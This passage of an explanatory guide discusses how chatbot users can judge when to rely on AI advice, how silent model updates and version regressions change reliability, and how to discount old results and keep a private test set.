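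People and models can also work separately and pool their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and models made different errors. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that split the work between a person and an AI also tended to have better results, though the split may not have been the cause.

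Comparing the work a user and a model do together with the better of the two alone sets a demanding standard, since the user has to know which one is better before she can choose it. If she doesn't know, or is responsible for the result, improving on her own work may be a good enough reason to use the model. But if her log shows that the model is clearly better than she is, she should override it only for a specific reason, such as a failed check.

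### Reducing over-reliance without causing under-reliance

Measures that make people more careful about wrong advice often make them reject more right advice too. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such measures with 400 people, who answered difficult questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

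| Measure | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. At these rates, if the model were right in 90 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would make people reject about 13 more right answers and accept about 2 fewer wrong ones. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The fall in acceptance of right advice could be due to chance, so highlighting might lead people to reject fewer right answers than this estimate.

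The reminder seems to have helped on both counts, but everyone answered the same two logic questions. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, it did not clearly improve their overall results. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

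Accurate information about a model can also make people too cautious. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time but claimed 80% confidence on average. Some participants learned that the AI was overconfident and got feedback on ten practice photographs. On the study's measures, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but the rate of rejecting right advice rose from 73% to 80%, and accuracy did not clearly improve. These participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though its answers were just as accurate. They would have done better to subtract 10 points from the stated confidence without trusting the answers any less.

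Showing people more of how an AI reached its answer often makes them follow its advice more, even when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. Participants who saw the two assessments separately followed the AI's overall advice more, whether it was right or wrong, but only when the assessments agreed. The AI was set to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people accept right advice more often but reject wrong advice less often.

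Feedback may determine whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers in the 2024 review. People working with AI tended to do better than either people or AI alone when they got both explanations and feedback, but worse than the better of the two when they got only explanations. Few experiments gave feedback, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The paper's interpretation is plausible, since people who see the right answers can learn which explanations to believe.

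Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that have helped. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which compared several versions for AI-assisted writing, found few clear differences in over- or under-reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people already answered before they saw any advice, so over-reliance may be worse in everyday use, where most people ask the chatbot straight away. The student could also answer first, but that would take most of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, so it makes sense mainly for important questions.

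Blanchard and colleagues found better evidence for measures that make checking easier. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In the earlier comparison, a link to the right page lowers *C* and may raise *s*. If a link cut the permit check from 2 minutes to 30 seconds, checking would be worthwhile whenever an error would lose the user more than about 6 minutes, instead of 25. Descriptions of where a model tends to fail also look promising, because they help a user choose which answers to check.

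## Revising the judgement when the model changes

The ecology student collected most of her results between September and November. The chatbot she opens in January may be a different system under the same name, so some of her log may no longer apply.

### What can change without the user noticing

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. A company can retrain the model, or leave it alone and rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. It can also change how the chatbot searches, limit how long it reasons, or send some requests to a weaker model. Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine companies. None of the seven that run both a chatbot and a service for programmers discloses exactly which version its chatbot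 is using at a given time. Even programmers can miss a change if they go by the model's name alone. For example, "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases of DeepSeek's model in nineteen months.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort so that users would wait less. It explained this change inside the product, but most users kept the new default. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

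One name can also cover several versions at once. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not in its Work and Codex products (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people assumed. Someone who tests a chatbot by typing and then relies on its spoken answers may be using a model they have never tested.

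Answers can also go out of date while the system stays the same. If the legal protection of a wading bird changes in January, an answer that was right in November becomes wrong. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* (2026) notes that a model without web search may rely on outdated information from its training. The student should therefore trust her old results on legal status less than those on what a 1998 paper found.

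Programmers can often request a fixed version of a model, but its behaviour may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one fixed version in June and again in August 2026. One component of the model's bias towards "yes" or "no" halved while another stayed the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. A log should therefore record the date as well as the model's name.

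### Better on average, worse at some things

When an update raises a model's average score, the new version usually gets some questions wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. Qwen3 was about 4 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 on average, even with its reasoning mode off. But when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen3 chose the howler monkey, while Qwen2.5 had correctly chosen the blue whale. Across five such updates, the old versions each solved 43 to 125 problems in one programming test, and the new versions each failed 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved.

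Whole abilities can also move in opposite directions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, gave three generations of four open model families the same five tests. Between Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, released in 2025, accuracy rose from 30% to 65% on BBQ, a test of social bias, but fell from 35% to 30% on TruthfulQA. With 200 questions per test, that fall could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline from the first Gemma's 45% on TruthfulQA.

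Across all the families and tests, scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, while chance alone would have produced a change of about 2.2. Of these changes, 47.5% were for the worse. The largest of these models is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to those.

Most of the evidence on commercial models comes from individual cases, such as the loss of quality when Anthropic made its coding agent respond faster and more briefly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several Claude models, in which code for databases and logins held up across versions but tasks requiring a strict data format often broke.

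### Discounting old results

After an update, it is usually better for the student to give her old results less weight than to count them in full or throw them away. She can do this by multiplying the numbers of old successes and failures by a factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose she had 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones from the old version, and has 9 right and 1 wrong from the new one. A discount factor of 0.3 shrinks the old record to 12 right and 3 wrong. Adding the new results gives 21 right out of 25, or 84%. Without a discount she would get 49 out of 60, or 82%, and the new results alone would give 90%. The discounted record serves as the prior in the beta-binomial rule, so she doesn't need to add any imagined results.

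The right factor depends on how much reliability tends to change between versions. An old success rate can mislead her about the new version because the old sample was small or because the model has changed. If she has *n* old results with a share *p* right, the first source of error has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If reliability typically changes by *v* (its standard deviation), the second has a variance of *v*². The factor *k* should make the old record count for as many new results as would give the same total variance:

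*p*(1 − *p*)/(*kn*) = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *v*²,

which gives

*k* = 1/(1 + *nv*²/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

The table shows the factor for a record that is 80% right.

| Typical change between versions | Factor for 10 old results | Factor for 50 | Factor for 200 | Most that any old record is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 178 new results |
| 10 points | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 16 new results |
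| 20 points | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4 new results |

A long record helps little after a big change. The last column shows that if versions typically differ by 10 points, even thousands of old results are worth no more than 16 new ones.

The average change that Fan and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 10 points once chance is removed. For 50 old results, that gives a factor of about 0.26, close to the 0.3 in the example. This is a reasonable starting value for a new model generation, but it is rough because it comes from small models and a handful of tests.

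She can apply a higher factor to her old results after a minor update, and should apply a lower one if the new results clash with them. If the company reverses a change, as Anthropic did, her results from before the change count almost fully again, and she should discount those from the weeks in between. A model that is still right 80% of the time would get three or fewer answers right in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten, so if the new version starts that badly, she should discard the old results. Each kind of task needs its own factor, because an update can improve one and damage another.

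The formula assumes that a change is as likely to make the model worse as better, but sometimes there is evidence of an improvement. In its own test of financial, medical and legal questions, OpenAI found that responses with a factual error were 68% less common with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. If the student's error rate of 20% fell by the same proportion, it would be about 6%. Her questions about marsh birds are too different from OpenAI's for her to assume that, but she has good reason to lower the factor and collect new results soon.

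Published findings also deserve less trust once the models change. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports experiments run in mid-2024 and repeated on newer models in January 2026. The newer models behaved noticeably differently and were better at betting on whichever of two forecasters had the stronger record.

### A personal test set

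The student can keep a set of tasks with known answers and run it again after an update. This gives her new results in an afternoon, which is faster than waiting for them to turn up in her work.

About 30 tasks is a realistic number. She should draw them at random from her log. If she picked only tasks the chatbot had failed, even an unchanged model would seem to have improved, because some of those failures would have been bad luck. She should run the set on the current version and save the answers, with the date and settings, as a baseline.

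Some results will change even if the model doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, respectively. At 7%, about two of her 30 answers would differ between runs. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a piece of database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every check one day and failed one of them the next day, and suggests that an unannounced change was the cause. A single changed result could just as well be ordinary variation, like some of the day-to-day differences that Full Fact recorded.

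To judge whether the update made a real difference, she can count the tasks that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. If it made no real difference, each change is equally likely to go either way. Five changes would then all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. Six new failures and no new successes are therefore fairly clear evidence of a decline, and in a set of 30 tasks they lower the success rate by 20 percentage points.

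With a set this size, she can detect only large changes. If an update broke a quarter of the tasks and fixed none, she would see at least six new failures about 80% of the time. A drop of 3 percentage points would break about one task in 30, and she would need more than 250 tasks for the same chance of detecting it. If she divides the 30 tasks among three kinds, she will notice only a near-collapse in any one of them, so she may do better to use all 30 on the kind that matters most.

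The set also has to stay private. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the test has become well known. He noted that OpenAI's livestream launching GPT-5.6 in July 2026 included pelicans on a tricycle, a bicycle and a pony. OpenAI may not have trained the model to draw them, but a good pelican is now weaker evidence of how well a model draws other things. The student's tasks are unlikely to attract that sort of attention, but she should still avoid posting them online and turn off any setting that lets the company train on her conversations.

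She can also spoil the test by rewording the prompts until the chatbot passes. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems in organisations, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. She could add ten recent tasks each time she runs the test. If the chatbot does much better on the old tasks than on equally hard new ones, she should suspect that the model or her prompts have become fitted to the old ones.

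She should rerun the set when the company announces a new version, when she changes her subscription or settings, and after a series of surprising errors. Some changes are unannounced, so it is also worth rerunning every couple of months. It should take less than an hour, because she already knows the right answers.

### Do users' opinions lag behind the models?

The best way to measure how quickly people revise their opinions of a model when it changes would be to follow the same people through several updates and compare their opinions with the model's measured accuracy. Ryser and colleagues called for such research in 2025. The limited evidence so far suggests that opinions can lag whether the model improves or gets worse, but it doesn't show by how many months.

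In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) artificially created outdated opinions. They had 162 Americans use one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks, such as writing a job enquiry. Beforehand, each participant saw a page that described the model either accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it, even though the people who expected a stronger model were, on average, using weaker ones. Whether the model had met participants' expectations predicted how their opinions changed, but the quality of their work did not. Each participant had only one session, so the gap might close after a few weeks of use.

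An update can make an AI more accurate but its users less successful, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in an older experiment, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants inspected boxes with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Over 75 rounds, they could learn which boxes it got wrong, for example blue squares. An update then raised its accuracy to 85%. People did better than those who kept the old AI if the update only removed errors, but worse if it introduced errors on other boxes, because they had to relearn when to trust it. These participants saw the result of every decision. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that users without such feedback may not relearn at all. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

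Evidence of outdated pessimism is weaker. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites a finding that people who see a system's weaknesses early underestimate it later. According to The Decoder, Karpathy argued in April 2026 that many people had formed their view of AI from the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, but he gave no figures. Willison quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who estimated in early 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, that "much less than 20%" of the people in his audiences had tried a model of that class. That informal estimate covers whether people had tried such models, not what they thought of them.

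Survey results can also be out of date by the time they are published. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 Americans thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. They were right, but they answered in May 2025, 16 months before the paper appeared.

Some users notice changes quickly. People began complaining about Claude Code soon after Anthropic lowered its default effort, although the company's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing straight away. Programmers who use a tool all day and can see whether their code works get far more feedback than most people. Even so, Anthropic initially had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation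 in complaints.

Outdated pessimism is probably harder to correct than outdated optimism because people miss improvements on tasks they avoid (Gans's abstention trap). The student stopped giving the chatbot paper titles and asking for the findings after it invented 6 of 15. When a new version arrives, she could try ten more titles and check the answers against the papers. If accuracy typically differs by 10 percentage points between versions, each of her 15 old results should count about 0.6 as much as a new one, and ten right answers would raise her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy from 60% to 81%.
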